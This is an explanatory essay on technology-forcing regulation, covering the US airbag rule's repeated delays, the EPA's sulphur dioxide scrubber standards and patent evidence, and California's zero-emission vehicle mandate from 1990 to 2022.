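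Few people wore the seat belts that the agency had required in all new cars since the late 1960s. In 1970 its head, Douglas Toms, put lap-belt use at 20 to 30 percent and shoulder-belt use at about 4 percent. He wanted a passive restraint, which protects people without their having to do anything. One kind is an airbag, which inflates in front of the occupant when a sensor detects the sudden deceleration of a crash. Another is a belt that closes around the occupant when the door shuts.

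The 1970 rule was a performance standard. It limited the injuries that a front-seat dummy the size of a man 5 feet 9 inches tall could register in a frontal crash into a barrier at 30 miles per hour. A company could use any passive device that met those limits. According to *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), a detailed history of the dispute, everyone treated it in practice as an airbag rule. Albaum had sat on the board of an insurers' safety institute that campaigned for airbags and supported his book, but he relies on archives and sworn testimony for the most contentious episodes.

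No production car had an airbag when the agency first proposed the rule. At a public meeting in August 1969, GM described a test in which an airbag threw back a dummy of a six-year-old with lethal force. Ford tried to demonstrate an airbag outside the hall, but it did not inflate when the engineer pressed the button. Yet in June 1970 GM proposed to build 150,000 cars with airbags in the 1973 model year and to make airbags standard on all its 1975 models. So the company with the most advanced programme thought the agency's date was about two years too early.

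### How the deadline moved

The table gives the main dates for front seats, from the accounts of Albaum, White and Lee and colleagues.

| Government action | Deadline for passive protection |
|---|---|
| July 1969, advance notice | 1 January 1972 |
| May 1970, proposal | 1 January 1973 |
| November 1970, rule | 1 July 1973 |
| March 1971, revised rule | 15 August 1973 |
| October 1971, further revision | 15 August 1975 |
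| 1975, extension | 31 August 1976 |
| December 1976, suspension | None |
| 1977, new rule | Large cars from model year 1982, all cars by 1984 |
| April 1981, delay | September 1982 for large cars |
| October 1981, rescission | None |
| 1984, reinstatement | 10 percent of 1987 models, rising to all 1990 models |

The two-year delay of October 1971 followed White House intervention. On 27 April, Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca of the Ford Motor Company met President Nixon. Ford complained about pollution controls and Iacocca about the cost of airbags. On the White House tape, Nixon responds to the pollution complaint with generalities but promises to see what he can do about airbags. His aide John Ehrlichman testified in 1994 that Nixon then told him to order the Secretary of Transportation, John Volpe, "to stop those [airbag] regulations". Volpe objected and appealed to Nixon, who refused to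 change his mind. In September, after officials had negotiated with the carmakers, Nixon approved a delay to the 1976 model year. Another aide told him that the companies found the new rule "entirely acceptable" but would say in public that they had wanted a later date.

Until then, companies could fit an ignition interlock, which stopped a car from starting unless the people in front had fastened their belts. Ford had repeatedly pressed the idea on the agency as a cheaper alternative to airbags. NHTSA had no research on whether the interlock would work, but it did raise belt use. A survey by the insurers' institute found 44 percent of city drivers wearing both lap and shoulder belts in cars with the interlock, against 8 percent in cars with the earlier warning buzzer. But drivers hated it, and many had it disconnected. In October 1974 Congress banned the government from requiring it, and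 gave itself 60 days to veto any future rule that required something other than seat belts.

Most of the carmakers had meanwhile gone to court. In December 1972 a federal appeals court ruled in *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* that NHTSA could require "the development of new technology" and did not have to wait for finished devices. But the court sent the rule back because the agency had no reliable way to measure whether a restraint worked. The law required objective tests, and results from the test dummy were not repeatable because its neck was too stiff and NHTSA had not specified how to build the head. One judge dissented on this point because he thought the agency could leave manufacturers to refine the measurements as they developed the technology. NHTSA adopted a better dummy in August 1973.

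### GM's airbag cars

GM built 1,000 Chevrolets with airbags in the 1973 model year and ordered 100,000 crash sensors from Eaton, the supplier that had led airbag development. GM scaled back its plans as the agency postponed the rule. In June 1973 GM's president, Edward Cole, wrote that the company was putting its production plans on hold, partly because the agency had still not settled the test. He asked the agency to defer the requirement indefinitely. That autumn Volvo complained that the delay had caused it to do work it might have to discard.

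GM offered airbags as an option on some large Cadillacs, Buicks and Oldsmobiles from the 1974 model year, but it sold only about 10,000 by 1976 and then stopped offering them. Lee and colleagues call this remarkably low, since buyers who chose airbags also avoided the hated interlock. The low sales are weaker evidence of indifference to airbags than they seem, partly because the oil crisis was ruining the market for large cars at the time. In a survey GM commissioned in 1971 but did not publish at the time, about half of 630 recent car buyers preferred airbags, even after hearing GM's price estimates. In a survey Chrysler published in 1972, only 3 percent preferred them, but Chrysler had first given people a list with many disadvantages for airbags and few for belts.

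GM's engineers also began to doubt that airbags were better than belts. In 1973 four of them reviewed 706 fatal crashes and judged that lap and shoulder belts would have saved 31 percent of the people killed, compared with 18 percent for airbags alone and 29 percent for airbags with lap belts. An actuary at Allstate, an insurer that campaigned for airbags, objected that the sample contained too many severe crashes. The larger disagreement was over whether to judge belts by how well they worked when worn or by how often people wore them. NHTSA expected belt use to fall to 20 percent once the interlock was gone. In December 1974 it estimated that belts with a simple reminder would save 2,700 lives a year, compared with 11,600 for airbags with lap belts.

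### Rescission and *State Farm*

William Coleman, who became Secretary of Transportation in 1975, found passive restraints technically and economically feasible. He suspended the requirement anyway in December 1976 because he expected the public to resist the devices. He proposed a trial on up to 500,000 cars instead. His successor, Brock Adams, dropped the trial and issued a new mandate within months. NHTSA assumed that companies would meet the mandate with airbags in 60 percent of new cars and automatic belts in the rest.

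By 1981 carmakers planned to fit automatic belts in about 99 percent of cars. Owners could easily detach most of these belts and leave them that way, a feature the agency had approved at a manufacturer's request. The industry was about to comply with the rule by using a device that might protect few of the people it was meant for. A crash test with the belt attached does not measure whether owners will keep it attached. In October the Reagan administration, which wanted to help a struggling industry, rescinded the rule. NHTSA argued that the rule would cost about $1 billion and might not increase belt use by even five percentage points.

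State Farm, another insurer, sued, and in June 1983 the Supreme Court held that the repeal was arbitrary. All nine justices agreed that if detachable belts were the problem, the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags, which the agency itself still described as effective. Five of them also thought it had dismissed the belts too quickly, because a person who reattached one would be protected on every later trip without doing anything more. Justice White wrote that an agency changing course had to supply a "reasoned analysis", and that courts should review the repeal of a safety rule by the same test as its adoption.

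The ruling made the standard harder to abandon, but it did not restore a deadline. Carmakers had been preparing to comply in September 1982. That October, NHTSA told the appeals court, based on information from the carmakers, that they could not comply before September 1985. The repeal, though unlawful, had therefore given the industry about three more years.

The department reinstated the requirement in 1984 and, according to a Justice Department brief, phased it in over four years from 1 September 1986. James Burnley writes in *Federalism and Transportation Safety Reforms*, his history of the rule, that the administration also gave the states "a major role in deciding whether the federal rule would be implemented". Companies could still choose automatic belts instead of airbags. Chrysler made driver airbags standard on all its domestic cars in 1988, and Ford began installing them the next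 year. In 1991, after companies had already chosen airbags, Congress turned the performance standard into a design standard by requiring airbags by name for both driver and front passenger. The law covered passenger cars made from 1 September 1997 and light trucks made from 1 September 1998.

### Why catalysts came first

Gerard and Lave compare the airbag rule with the emission limits and conclude that the results differed because of politics and procedure, not because airbags were harder or costlier to adopt. NHTSA could postpone its own deadline, but only Congress could postpone the emission deadline by more than a year. Carmakers could therefore hope that lobbying would remove the airbag requirement altogether, and they risked wasting any money they spent on airbag factories.

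The White House meeting of 1971 is good evidence for this view. Ford's executives raised both complaints with the president, who had the airbag rule delayed within months but could not have moved the emission date without Congress. Toms said openly that autumn that his agency had held the industry's "feet to the fire" but that "we can back off", which gave any company reading this a reason to wait.

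Congress can still change a date set in a statute, however. It later postponed the full emission limits to 1980 and 1981, and it banned the interlock after drivers complained. Putting a deadline in a statute makes changing it slower and more public, which may be enough to make firms start building. It does less to protect a requirement that voters come to dislike.

Lee and colleagues' objection about catalysts also applies to airbags. The few airbags that the industry had on the road by 1973 are weak evidence of how hard the device was to perfect. This is mainly a criticism of Gerard and Lave's method, since Lee and colleagues do not measure which technology was harder to perfect.

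The engineering history in Albaum gives the objection more weight. An airbag had to work in every crash it was designed for and almost never go off by accident, and engineers had to fit the sensors and bags to each model. A Ford engineer said in 1970 that it would need the reliability of a spacecraft. Even Eaton, which had good reason to want an early mandate, told the agency that companies could not meet the timetable for all cars, seats and types of crash. A badly designed airbag is also more dangerous than a failed catalyst, which lets out some extra pollution. When passenger airbags became common, they injured and killed children and small adults, and in 1998 Congress ordered a safer generation of them.

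These difficulties could justify a delay of some years, and perhaps a longer exemption for small cars, but they hardly explain why the requirement took until 1990. GM's engineers had proposed putting airbags in every 1975 model. Suppliers had also done much of the work on catalysts, so dependence on suppliers does not clearly distinguish airbags from catalysts.

John Graham's *Auto Safety* (1989) gives customers most of the credit for the airbags of the late 1980s. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, Graham argues that carmakers came to see that buyers would pay for safety. Albaum partly agrees, saying that customers thought airbags safer than automatic belts and that demand then spread airbags to Canada, Australia and much of Europe. But when Chrysler chose airbags, the 1984 rule already required some passive restraint in a quarter of 1988 models and in all cars two years later. The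 rule obliged companies to install a passive restraint, and demand helps explain why they chose airbags. Lee and colleagues also dispute Graham's account with patent data that link airbag invention to regulatory pressure.

Mashaw and Harfst put more weight on the courts. In their account, court defeats over new rules pushed NHTSA away from forcing technology and towards recalling defective cars, where judges supported it. When it returned to writing rules after 1991, it mostly required companies to use existing technology more widely.

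Lee and colleagues call the emission and airbag rules close to an ideal "natural experiment", because the same companies faced both at the same time. The comparison counts against explanations that apply equally to both rules, such as the industry's hostility to regulation or its lack of engineers. It cannot isolate the effect of the statutory date, because the rules also differed in their technology, their treatment in court and how much drivers noticed them. An early airbag deadline set by Congress would have been the most useful further evidence, but the 1991 law came too late, when driver airbags were already helping to sell cars.

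## Sulphur dioxide scrubbers: a standard built around one technology

The 1970 Act also required the EPA to limit sulphur dioxide from new coal-fired power stations. Congress had set the car limits itself, but it let the agency set this one, and the agency based it on the performance of one device, the scrubber.

A scrubber, or flue gas desulphurisation unit, cleans the gas after the coal has burned. In the commonest kind, the gas rises through a tower and meets a spray of ground limestone and water. The limestone is alkaline and captures the acidic sulphur dioxide:

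CaCO₃ + SO₂ → CaSO₃ + CO₂

A wet scrubber produces a sludge, which the operator must dispose of or treat with air to make gypsum for wallboard. A dry scrubber sprays the chemical so finely that the water evaporates and leaves a powder. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) reports that modern wet scrubbers can remove 95 percent or more of the sulphur dioxide, while the leading dry type removes 80 to 90 percent at considerably lower cost. A power company can also burn coal that is naturally low in sulphur, or clean its coal first, although commercial cleaning removes less than 30 percent of the sulphur.

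### Three scrubbers and a national limit

Battersea power station in London had a scrubber in 1926 that used the alkaline water of the Thames. American power companies installed none commercially until the late 1960s. The pilot version of one early design removed 98 percent of the sulphur dioxide, but the full-sized units clogged, and a redesign made them more reliable but less effective at removing the gas. According to Taylor's doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Government Actions on Innovative Activities* (2001), only three commercial scrubbers ran at American power stations in 1971, and by the end of that year the oldest had just closed or was about to.

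In December 1971 the EPA nevertheless set a limit that assumed scrubbers worked. New coal plants could emit no more than 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units, a measure of the heat in the fuel. The Act said the limit had to reflect the best system of emission reduction that had been "adequately demonstrated", taking cost into account. The EPA found that scrubbers removing at least 70 percent met this description. The high-sulphur eastern coal that most plants burned would give off about 4 pounds without controls, which gives the limit:

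4 × (1 − 0.70) = 1.2

This was formally a feasibility-based standard, but it came close to forcing technology because the EPA was treating a device with three users as ready for a whole industry. Power companies sued, arguing that nobody had adequately demonstrated scrubbers, and the EPA worried that its finding would not survive repeated challenges.

The agency responded by paying for the demonstration itself, funding three prototype scrubbers in 1972 at a plant of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company. Taylor and colleagues describe the test site as key to the scrubbers now used around the world. Public research spending on sulphur dioxide control peaked in fiscal year 1975.

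Corrosion damaged early scrubbers, and solids settled out of the liquid and blocked them. Some crews had to shut down a unit after a few days and clear it with shovels, jackhammers or dynamite. Witnesses at an EPA hearing in autumn 1973 described clogging, corrosion and mechanical faults at large units in Illinois and Kansas, while a smaller one in Louisville had only minor trouble. By 1976 the average scrubber ran about 80 to 95 percent of the hours its boiler did.

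The number of American scrubber suppliers grew from one in 1971 to sixteen by the end of the decade. The limit on new plants explains only part of this growth. Taylor calculates that 72 percent of the scrubbers started up between 1973 and 1976 were on existing plants, which came under state plans like the one Union Electric fought. Only about a tenth of the new coal boilers of those years had scrubbers. Many of the others had been planned before the limit applied, and a new plant could also comply by burning low-sulphur coal.

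### The percentage rule of 1979

Most low-sulphur coal lay in the western states, far from most power stations, which burned coal from eastern mines. If power companies complied by switching to western coal, eastern miners would lose work. Eastern coal interests therefore wanted a rule that made plants clean their gas whatever coal they burned. Environmental groups wanted scrubbers to bring emissions from new plants below 1.2 pounds. In 1977 this alliance persuaded Congress to require new plants to remove a percentage of the sulphur dioxide they would otherwise emit.

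The EPA then spent almost two years deciding on the percentage. One office wanted 90 percent from every plant, which Taylor says was the most that the best scrubbers could then achieve. Another favoured lowering the emissions ceiling to 0.55 pounds and letting some plants scrub less. The National Coal Association claimed that this ceiling would rule out 75 to 100 percent of the coal mined in Ohio, Illinois, Indiana and parts of two other states. Its estimate left out major eastern deposits of low-sulphur coal, but the EPA could not ignore the complaint because the Senate Majority Leader, Robert Byrd, came from coal-producing West Virginia.

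The final rule, issued in June 1979, gave new plants two ways to comply:

- remove 90 percent and emit no more than 1.2 pounds per million British thermal units;
- remove 70 percent and emit no more than 0.6 pounds.

The second option suited dry scrubbers on plants burning low-sulphur coal. The 1977 law did not let the EPA name a device, so the rule was formally a performance standard. But no coal could meet it without treatment, and cleaning coal before burning it removed too little sulphur. In effect, the rule was a design standard that let companies choose only the type of scrubber. Lee and colleagues contrast it with the car limits for this reason.

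The rule covered only plants on which construction began after September 1978 and old plants that owners substantially modified, so a company could avoid it by keeping an old plant running. Partly for this reason, suppliers sold fewer scrubbers in the 1980s than they had expected.

### Patents, costs and removal rates before 1990

To trace how these rules affected invention, Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell assembled two sets of patents. The first contained 2,681 American patents issued between 1887 and 1997, drawn from the classes that the Patent Office's own examiner searched. The second was a narrower set of 1,237 patents found by keywords in their titles and abstracts. They compared these with about forty years of public research spending, the proceedings of the industry's main technical conference, interviews with experts, and cost and operating records from power plants.

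Until the late 1960s inventors filed no more than four relevant patents a year, although the federal government had funded research since 1955. Filings began to rise in 1967, when Congress considered national standards but did not adopt them. After the 1970 Act, filings never fell below 76 a year. They were highest in 1978, 1979, 1988 and 1992. All but the 1988 peak came soon after Congress or the EPA had acted. That peak followed a failed attempt in Congress to make existing plants cut their emissions, and the experts whom Taylor and colleagues interviewed attributed it to the expectation that such a law was coming.

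In a simple regression, the timing of these rules and of the failed bill explained 64 percent of the variation in the narrower set of patents and 39 percent in the broader one. Research spending explained 4 percent of the variation in the broader set. This comparison probably understates how much the research mattered. The researchers used their own judgment to choose the years in which inventors were likely to be responding to each event, which made a close fit easier, and operators can learn a great deal from a test plant without anyone patenting it.

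The 1979 rule also changed what people invented. Patents on cleaning coal before combustion had grown quickly in the early 1970s, when cleaned coal could help a new plant comply. They fell sharply after the rule made cleaned coal insufficient for compliance, while work on dry scrubbers increased. A standard built around one device can therefore speed up work on that device and reduce work on alternatives, including some that might have become cheaper.

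Costs fell as operators gained experience. Records from 88 power plants show that each time the total electricity generated with wet limestone scrubbers doubled, the adjusted cost of running them fell to 83 percent of its previous level. As a formula:

cost after n doublings = original cost × 0.83ⁿ

Three doublings would cut the cost by about 43 percent. Part of the improvement came from staffing. In the late 1970s, a mechanical engineer typically supervised boiler workers who also ran the scrubber. In the 1980s, companies hired chemical engineers or trained specialists for the job.

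The capital cost of a new scrubber also fell by half over about twenty years, measured for a standard unit removing 90 percent of the sulphur dioxide at a 500-megawatt plant burning high-sulphur coal. By 1989, less than twenty years after the power industry had called scrubbers unproven, the best wet scrubbers removed 95 percent. A study of 111 installations found that at most of them the scrubber accounted for 1 percent or less of the time the plant was unavailable.

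Rubin, Taylor and colleagues (2004) found that in other countries, too, scrubbers spread after governments adopted rules strict enough to require or encourage them. By the time of that study, about 30 percent of American coal-fired capacity had scrubbers.

### What changed under tradable permits

In 1990 Congress replaced the percentage requirement with a market in permits, each of which allowed a plant to emit one ton of sulphur dioxide. The government fixed the total number of permits, and a company that emitted less than its allocation could sell the spare ones. The law covered about 260 of the dirtiest generating units from 1995 and most coal plants from 2000, with total emissions then limited to roughly half their 1980 level.

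Economists had predicted that such a market would encourage more innovation than a fixed standard. David Popp, an economist at Syracuse University, noticed that scrubber patents had instead peaked before trading began. In *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, a 2001 working paper published in a journal in 2003, he asks whether the kind of invention had changed.

The 1990 law may have encouraged more effective scrubbers because it rewarded owners for removing extra sulphur dioxide. Suppose a plant would emit 40,000 tons a year without a scrubber. A scrubber that removes 90 percent leaves 4,000 tons, and one that removes 95 percent leaves 2,000. Under the 1979 rule, the owner gained nothing from the more effective scrubber and wasted any extra money spent running it. Under the 1990 law, that scrubber reduced the number of permits the owner needed by 2,000, which was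 worth $200,000 a year at $100 each, roughly the price in the market's early years. Making a scrubber cheaper to run saved the owner money under both systems.

Popp used scrubber data from an annual federal survey of power plants for 1985 to 1997. From an initial 193 coal plants, he analysed 180 scrubbers, excluding those that removed half the sulphur dioxide or less and those whose installation dates did not match the regulations on record. The removal rates fit the explanation well. Of 41 scrubbers installed under the 1979 rule, 18 removed exactly 90 percent and only seven removed more. Most of the rest qualified for the 70 percent option. Of 26 installed in the 1990s outside the earlier federal rules, 19 removed at least 95 percent. The cluster at 90 percent supports the version of the cap claim in which firms stop at the required level.

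To connect the scrubbers with inventions, Popp estimated the stock of useful knowledge in each year from patents granted since 1900:

K(t) = Σ e^(−0.1s) × (1 − e^(−0.25(s+1))) × P(t − s)

Here P(t − s) is the number of patents granted s years before year t. The first factor makes old patents count for less as they become obsolete, and the second makes new ones count for more as engineers learn about them. With these values, a patent has its greatest effect four years after it is granted. Popp then tested whether a larger stock was associated with scrubbers that removed more sulphur dioxide or cost less. The removal analysis controlled for factors such as regulations and the price of low-sulphur coal, and the cost analysis for factors such as the plant's size and location.

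| Estimated effect four years after grant | Earlier patents | Patents from the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide removed, per patent | +0.0003 percentage points | +0.024 percentage points |
| Sulphur dioxide removed, per year's patents | +0.02 to 0.03 points | +1.58 points |
| Annual running cost of a scrubber, per patent | −$4,077 | −$6,445 |

The average scrubber cost about $3.05 million a year to run, in 1982 dollars, so each patent saved little at any one plant. Across the industry, however, Popp estimates that an average patent from before 1990 saved power companies about $6 million over the life of their scrubbers. American industry typically spent about $1.5 million on research per patent. Invention under the old rules was therefore worth the money, but it made compliance cheaper rather than making the air cleaner.

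Taylor and colleagues doubt that the permit market was better for innovation. They argue that most of the improvement in cost and removal came before 1990, and that the best scrubbers had already reached 95 percent removal. They also agree with the legal scholar David Driesen's argument that trading gives a plant with high costs a reason to buy permits instead of improving.

The two accounts can be reconciled. Suppliers could build a 95 percent scrubber by 1989, but most American plants under the 1979 rule had no reason to buy one until permits were introduced. Some of the rise in the 1990s may therefore reflect companies buying equipment that already existed.

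Popp tested this possibility by assuming that a patent had its greatest effect 17 years after it was granted, so that inventions of the late 1970s would matter most in the mid-1990s. The older patents still had almost no effect on removal. This evidence is useful but not decisive, because he had only 26 scrubbers from the 1990s and the stock of new patents grew every year of that decade, so any other steady improvement could look like an effect of patents in his results. His data support the claim that plants began to install better scrubbers more strongly than the claim that new inventions were the cause.

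Permits also reduced the number of scrubbers that companies needed. Many companies switched to western coal, which railway deregulation had made much cheaper to deliver, while a few plants installed very effective scrubbers. Suppliers had expected a large market for cheap dry scrubbers on old plants, but the 1990 law ended that prospect. Public research programmes closed during the decade, though the wet scrubber was mature by then. Defenders of trading can fairly reply that it arrived too late to show what it would do for a younger technology.

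The law also gave extra permits to companies that installed controls removing at least 90 percent of the sulphur dioxide. This gave them a reason to scrub besides the price of permits, which makes the effect of trading harder to isolate.

The studies measure how much better and cheaper scrubbers became, but they don't test whether scrubbers were the cheapest way to cut sulphur dioxide. The 1979 standard required scrubbers at new plants partly because Congress wanted to protect eastern miners from competition with western coal. Once companies could choose how to cut emissions, scrubbers accounted for about 45 percent of the reductions in 1995, and switching fuels, mainly to low-sulphur coal, accounted for the rest.

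## California's zero-emission vehicle mandate, 1990 to 2026

In 1990, the year Congress replaced the scrubber requirement with tradable permits, California adopted a mandate that allowed trading. From 1998, all large carmakers would have to sell a fixed share of cars with no exhaust emissions, but those that fell short could buy credits from those that exceeded their share. The state's clean-air agency, the California Air Resources Board, relaxed this zero-emission vehicle mandate several times and later tightened it. Since June 2025, the federal government has blocked the strictest version.

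The Board approved the rule on 28 September 1990 as a small part of a programme on cleaner cars and fuels. Zero-emission vehicles had to make up 2 percent of a large carmaker's California sales of cars and light trucks in model years 1998 to 2000, 5 percent in 2001 and 2002, and 10 percent from 2003. Seven companies sold enough vehicles, 35,000 a year, to face the rule in full: Chrysler, Ford, GM, Honda, Mazda, Nissan and Toyota (Collantes and Sperling, 2008, *The origin of California's zero emission vehicle mandate*). Medium-sized companies had until 2003, and small ones were exempt.

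The Board set the percentages in its own regulations, not in a statute, so it could change them by a vote, much as the federal safety agency could move the airbag deadline. It also committed to reviewing the rule every two years. The governor appoints and can replace the Board's members, and the legislature sets its budget, but Collantes and Sperling found that all sides respected its independence. Sperling joined the Board in 2007. Their study draws on the hearing record and about 50 confidential interviews with people from government, carmakers, environmental groups, electricity companies and the scientific community.

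### Why the Board thought batteries would be ready

In 1988, ozone in the Los Angeles region exceeded the federal standard on 176 days, and California risked losing federal money for roads if it could not show progress. Don Drachand, who ran the Board's vehicle emissions division, expected growth in population and driving to cancel out much of the gain from cleaner engines. His staff had also found that exhaust controls deteriorated considerably as cars aged. Electric cars have no exhaust controls to deteriorate, so he concluded that the state would eventually have to require zero emissions.

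But his own staff had recently reported that battery cars offered little promise. Lead-acid batteries, the only practical kind, cost too much and stored about 35 watt-hours per kilogram, compared with about 2,000 for petrol. Early drafts of the programme therefore did not require electric cars.

GM changed the Board's mind. On 3 January 1990, at the Los Angeles Auto Show, its chairman, Roger Smith, presented a two-seat electric prototype called the Impact. He said it reached 60 miles per hour in eight seconds and could go 124 miles on a charge. He also said its batteries would need replacing about every 20,000 miles, at a cost of $1,500, and that GM was only two-thirds of the way to a car it could produce and market. Many officials and campaigners remembered the speech as a promise to sell electric cars by 1996, and the Board cited such a plan in its formal justification for the rule. Collantes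 and Sperling think Smith was more cautious than that. They write that a test drive of the Impact impressed Drachand and his staff more than the speech and gave them the confidence to propose a mandate.

GM had built the Impact without being legally required to, partly to show that it led the industry in technology. It expected the car to make up perhaps 0.5 percent of its sales. The Board required four times that share and obliged GM's rivals to enter the same small market. Some people at GM had known that regulators could use Smith's statements against the company, but supporters of the project welcomed the mandate because it helped them justify further spending. When regulators respond to a promising prototype with a strict requirement, they give other companies a reason to keep their own prototypes secret.

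The Board's evidence on cost was thin. Its staff estimated that an electric car would cost $1,350 more than a comparable petrol car, and at most $3,500 more, apparently without counting the home charger. They had consulted engineers from a firm that helped develop the Impact, but did not study how many people would buy an electric car. Andrew Wortman, a Board member with an industry background, said that owners would have to spend $3,000 to $4,000 on new batteries every 15 months. No other member seconded his motion to drop the mandate.

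Drachand and his staff knew that lead-acid batteries would not be good enough, but they expected the electronics industry to develop better ones and the mandate to speed up that work. They also had the catalytic converter in mind, since carmakers had called the 1975 limits infeasible and then fitted catalysts to most new cars. Collantes and Sperling argue that the Board underestimated how much electric cars differed from catalysts in cost, customer acceptance and technical difficulty. Drivers hardly notice a catalyst, but they would notice a car that had a third or less of the usual range and took hours to recharge. Carmakers could comply only if enough customers agreed to buy the cars. One industry interviewee complained that the Board was "mandating a new technology, and volume, and a schedule" all at once.

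California law required the Board's rules to be neutral between technologies, so the mandate required zero emissions without mentioning batteries. The staff admitted at the hearing that only battery cars were likely to qualify at first. Like the percentage rule for scrubbers, this was a performance standard that initially worked as a design standard.

Carmakers opposed the mandate in 1990, but not very hard, because it would not apply for eight years and other parts of the programme worried them more. Senior managers at GM expected to negotiate the percentages down later. The oil companies concentrated on defeating a requirement to sell methanol and other alternative fuels, and campaigned against the electric car mandate only at the 1996 review. The reviews let the Board correct its mistakes, but they also gave companies a good reason to comply slowly and argue later.

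### How credits work

Suppose a carmaker sold 100,000 cars in California in 1998 under the original rule. It needed 2,000 zero-emission cars. If it sold only 1,500, it could make up the other 500 with credits that it had saved from earlier years or bought from another company. It could also pay a fine of $5,000 for each missing car:

500 × $5,000 = $2.5 million

The fine would in practice have capped the price of a credit at $5,000, because a company could pay the fine instead. A carmaker that sold 100,000 cars in the state, none of them electric, would have owed $10 million, or $100 per car. At the 10 percent level planned for 2003, it would have owed $500 per car.

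This fine was much milder than the sales ban in the 1970 Clean Air Act, which the EPA had found almost impossible to use against Chrysler. California could collect $100 per car without closing a factory, so companies had more reason to believe that it would. But a carmaker losing more than $5,000 on each electric car would do better to pay the fine.

Small companies did not have to comply with the mandate, but they could earn credits and sell them. A specialist maker of electric cars could therefore earn income from its larger competitors.

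In 1998 the Board began giving partial credits to extremely clean cars that still had an engine. In 2001 it divided the 10 percent requirement into three categories, as the Board's fact sheet *2003 Zero Emission Vehicle Program Changes* (2004) explains:

| Share of sales, in credits | Board's name | Qualifying vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | Gold | Battery or hydrogen fuel cell cars |
| 2 percent | Silver | Very clean cars with electric drive or similar technology, mainly hybrids |
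| 6 percent | Bronze | Very clean petrol cars with a 15-year or 150,000-mile emissions warranty |

The same carmaker with 100,000 sales would now need 10,000 credits, of which 2,000 had to be gold, 2,000 silver and 6,000 bronze. If a hybrid earned 0.4 of a credit for its electric equipment, the company needed 5,000 hybrids to fill the silver category. If a very clean petrol car earned 0.2 of a credit, it needed 30,000 of those for the bronze. With one credit for each battery car, the full bill would be:

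2,000 battery cars + 5,000 hybrids + 30,000 petrol cars = 37,000 cars

The Board cut the requirement for electric cars from 10,000 to 2,000 but extended the mandate to more than a third of the company's sales. Whether this was a retreat depends on whether the mandate was meant to clean the air or to promote electric cars.

### Revisions from 1996 to 2022

The table shows how the requirement for cars with no exhaust emissions changed. It draws on the fact sheet and the California Air Resources Board's *California Light-Duty Motor Vehicle Emission Control Timeline*.

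| Year | Decision | Effect on zero-emission cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Original rule | 2 percent in 1998, 5 percent in 2001, 10 percent in 2003 |
| 1996 | Board drops the early years | Nothing required until 2003, then 10 percent |
| 1998 | Board introduces partial credits | Very clean petrol cars can fill part of the 10 percent |
| 2001 | Board creates three categories | 2 percent from 2003 |
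| 2002 | Federal judge blocks the 2001 version | Not enforceable for 2003 and 2004 models |
| 2003 | Board restarts the rule for 2005 models | 2 percent, or a small number of fuel cell cars plus more hybrids |
| 2009 | Board adopts new rules | Up to 65,000 cleaner vehicles by 2012, not all of them fully electric |
| 2012 | Board approves Advanced Clean Cars | Requirements for models through 2025 |
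| 2022 | Board approves Advanced Clean Cars II | 35 percent of 2026 models, rising to 100 percent of 2035 models |

In 1996 the Board accepted that batteries better than lead-acid would not be available in quantity by 1998. The seven large carmakers committed to making and selling electric cars anyway. In 2001 the Board cited cost, lead time and technical obstacles, and estimated that companies would have to produce between 4,450 and 15,450 zero-emission vehicles starting in 2003. The range was wide partly because some cars earned more credits than others.

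Before that requirement could take effect, carmakers and dealers went to federal court. Federal law reserves fuel economy standards for the national government, and the 2001 version had given hybrids credits based partly on their fuel economy. In June 2002 a judge issued a preliminary injunction that stopped the Board from enforcing the 2001 changes for two model years. In April 2003 the Board removed every reference to fuel economy, and the two sides agreed to end the case without a final ruling on whether California could require electric cars. Carmakers had gained two years from the flaw in the credit formula. The Board fixed the rule in ten months, which was probably faster than Congress would have amended a statute.

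The 2003 version also let a company replace its battery cars with hybrids if it built its share of the 250 hydrogen fuel cell cars required from the whole industry by 2008. A carmaker with a fifth of the market could therefore build 50 fuel cell cars and some additional hybrids instead of 2,000 battery cars. The industry's requirement then rose steeply, to 25,000 fuel cell cars in 2012–2014 and 50,000 in 2015–2017. Fuel cells did not develop that quickly. In 2014 California had ten working hydrogen stations, while carmakers were selling battery cars such as the Nissan Leaf and the Tesla Model S. The Board had eased the battery requirement because of the state of the technology, but its new forecast for fuel cells turned out worse than its forecast for batteries.

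The 2022 rule was strict in a different way from the original, and it was technology-forcing only in a loose sense, if at all. Several companies were already selling electric cars in large numbers when the Board adopted it, and it let plug-in hybrids count towards the total. Engineers knew how to build the cars, but it was uncertain whether companies could build enough of them at a price people would pay, and whether there would be enough chargers.

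### What the carmakers built

Together, the major carmakers placed over 4,000 battery cars in California between 1998 and 2003, according to the Board's *2003 Zero Emission Vehicle Program Changes*. That six-year total is roughly the Board's lowest 2001 estimate of how many cars the new programme would require at its start. GM began leasing its EV1, the production version of the Impact, in 1996, but later took the cars back and scrapped most of them. In 1997 Honda began leasing the EV Plus, the first battery car from a major carmaker that did not use lead-acid batteries.

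From 1998 to 2002 the Board required no fixed percentage of electric cars, so carmakers supplied them to keep promises made in 1996 or to earn credits for later use. The 10 percent requirement was still due in 2003. This supports the view that companies can be moved to act by the prospect of a strict requirement. But it does not clearly show that an unenacted rule works better than an enacted one, because the 2003 requirement was already law.

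The two sides also disagreed about demand. The Board claimed that customers quickly took the cars and asked for more, and thousands of electric car owners wrote to support the programme in 2000. But enthusiasts' willingness to lease the first few thousand cars is weak evidence that electric cars could make up a tenth of all sales. In 2000 California was offering buyers up to $9,000, more than the Board's highest estimate in 1990 of the extra cost of an electric car. Carmakers had little reason to advertise cars they expected to lose money on, so the low numbers do not show how many people would have bought one.

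The Board also credits the mandate with advances in hybrids, fuel cells and petrol cars with very low emissions. The claim is more convincing for petrol cars than for hybrids. Partial credits gave every large carmaker a direct reason to sell very clean petrol cars with long warranties, and by 2004 the Board was reporting large numbers of them on the road. Toyota began selling the Prius in Japan in 1997, before California gave any credit for hybrids, so the mandate did not bring about their invention, though it may have helped to bring more of them to the state sooner.

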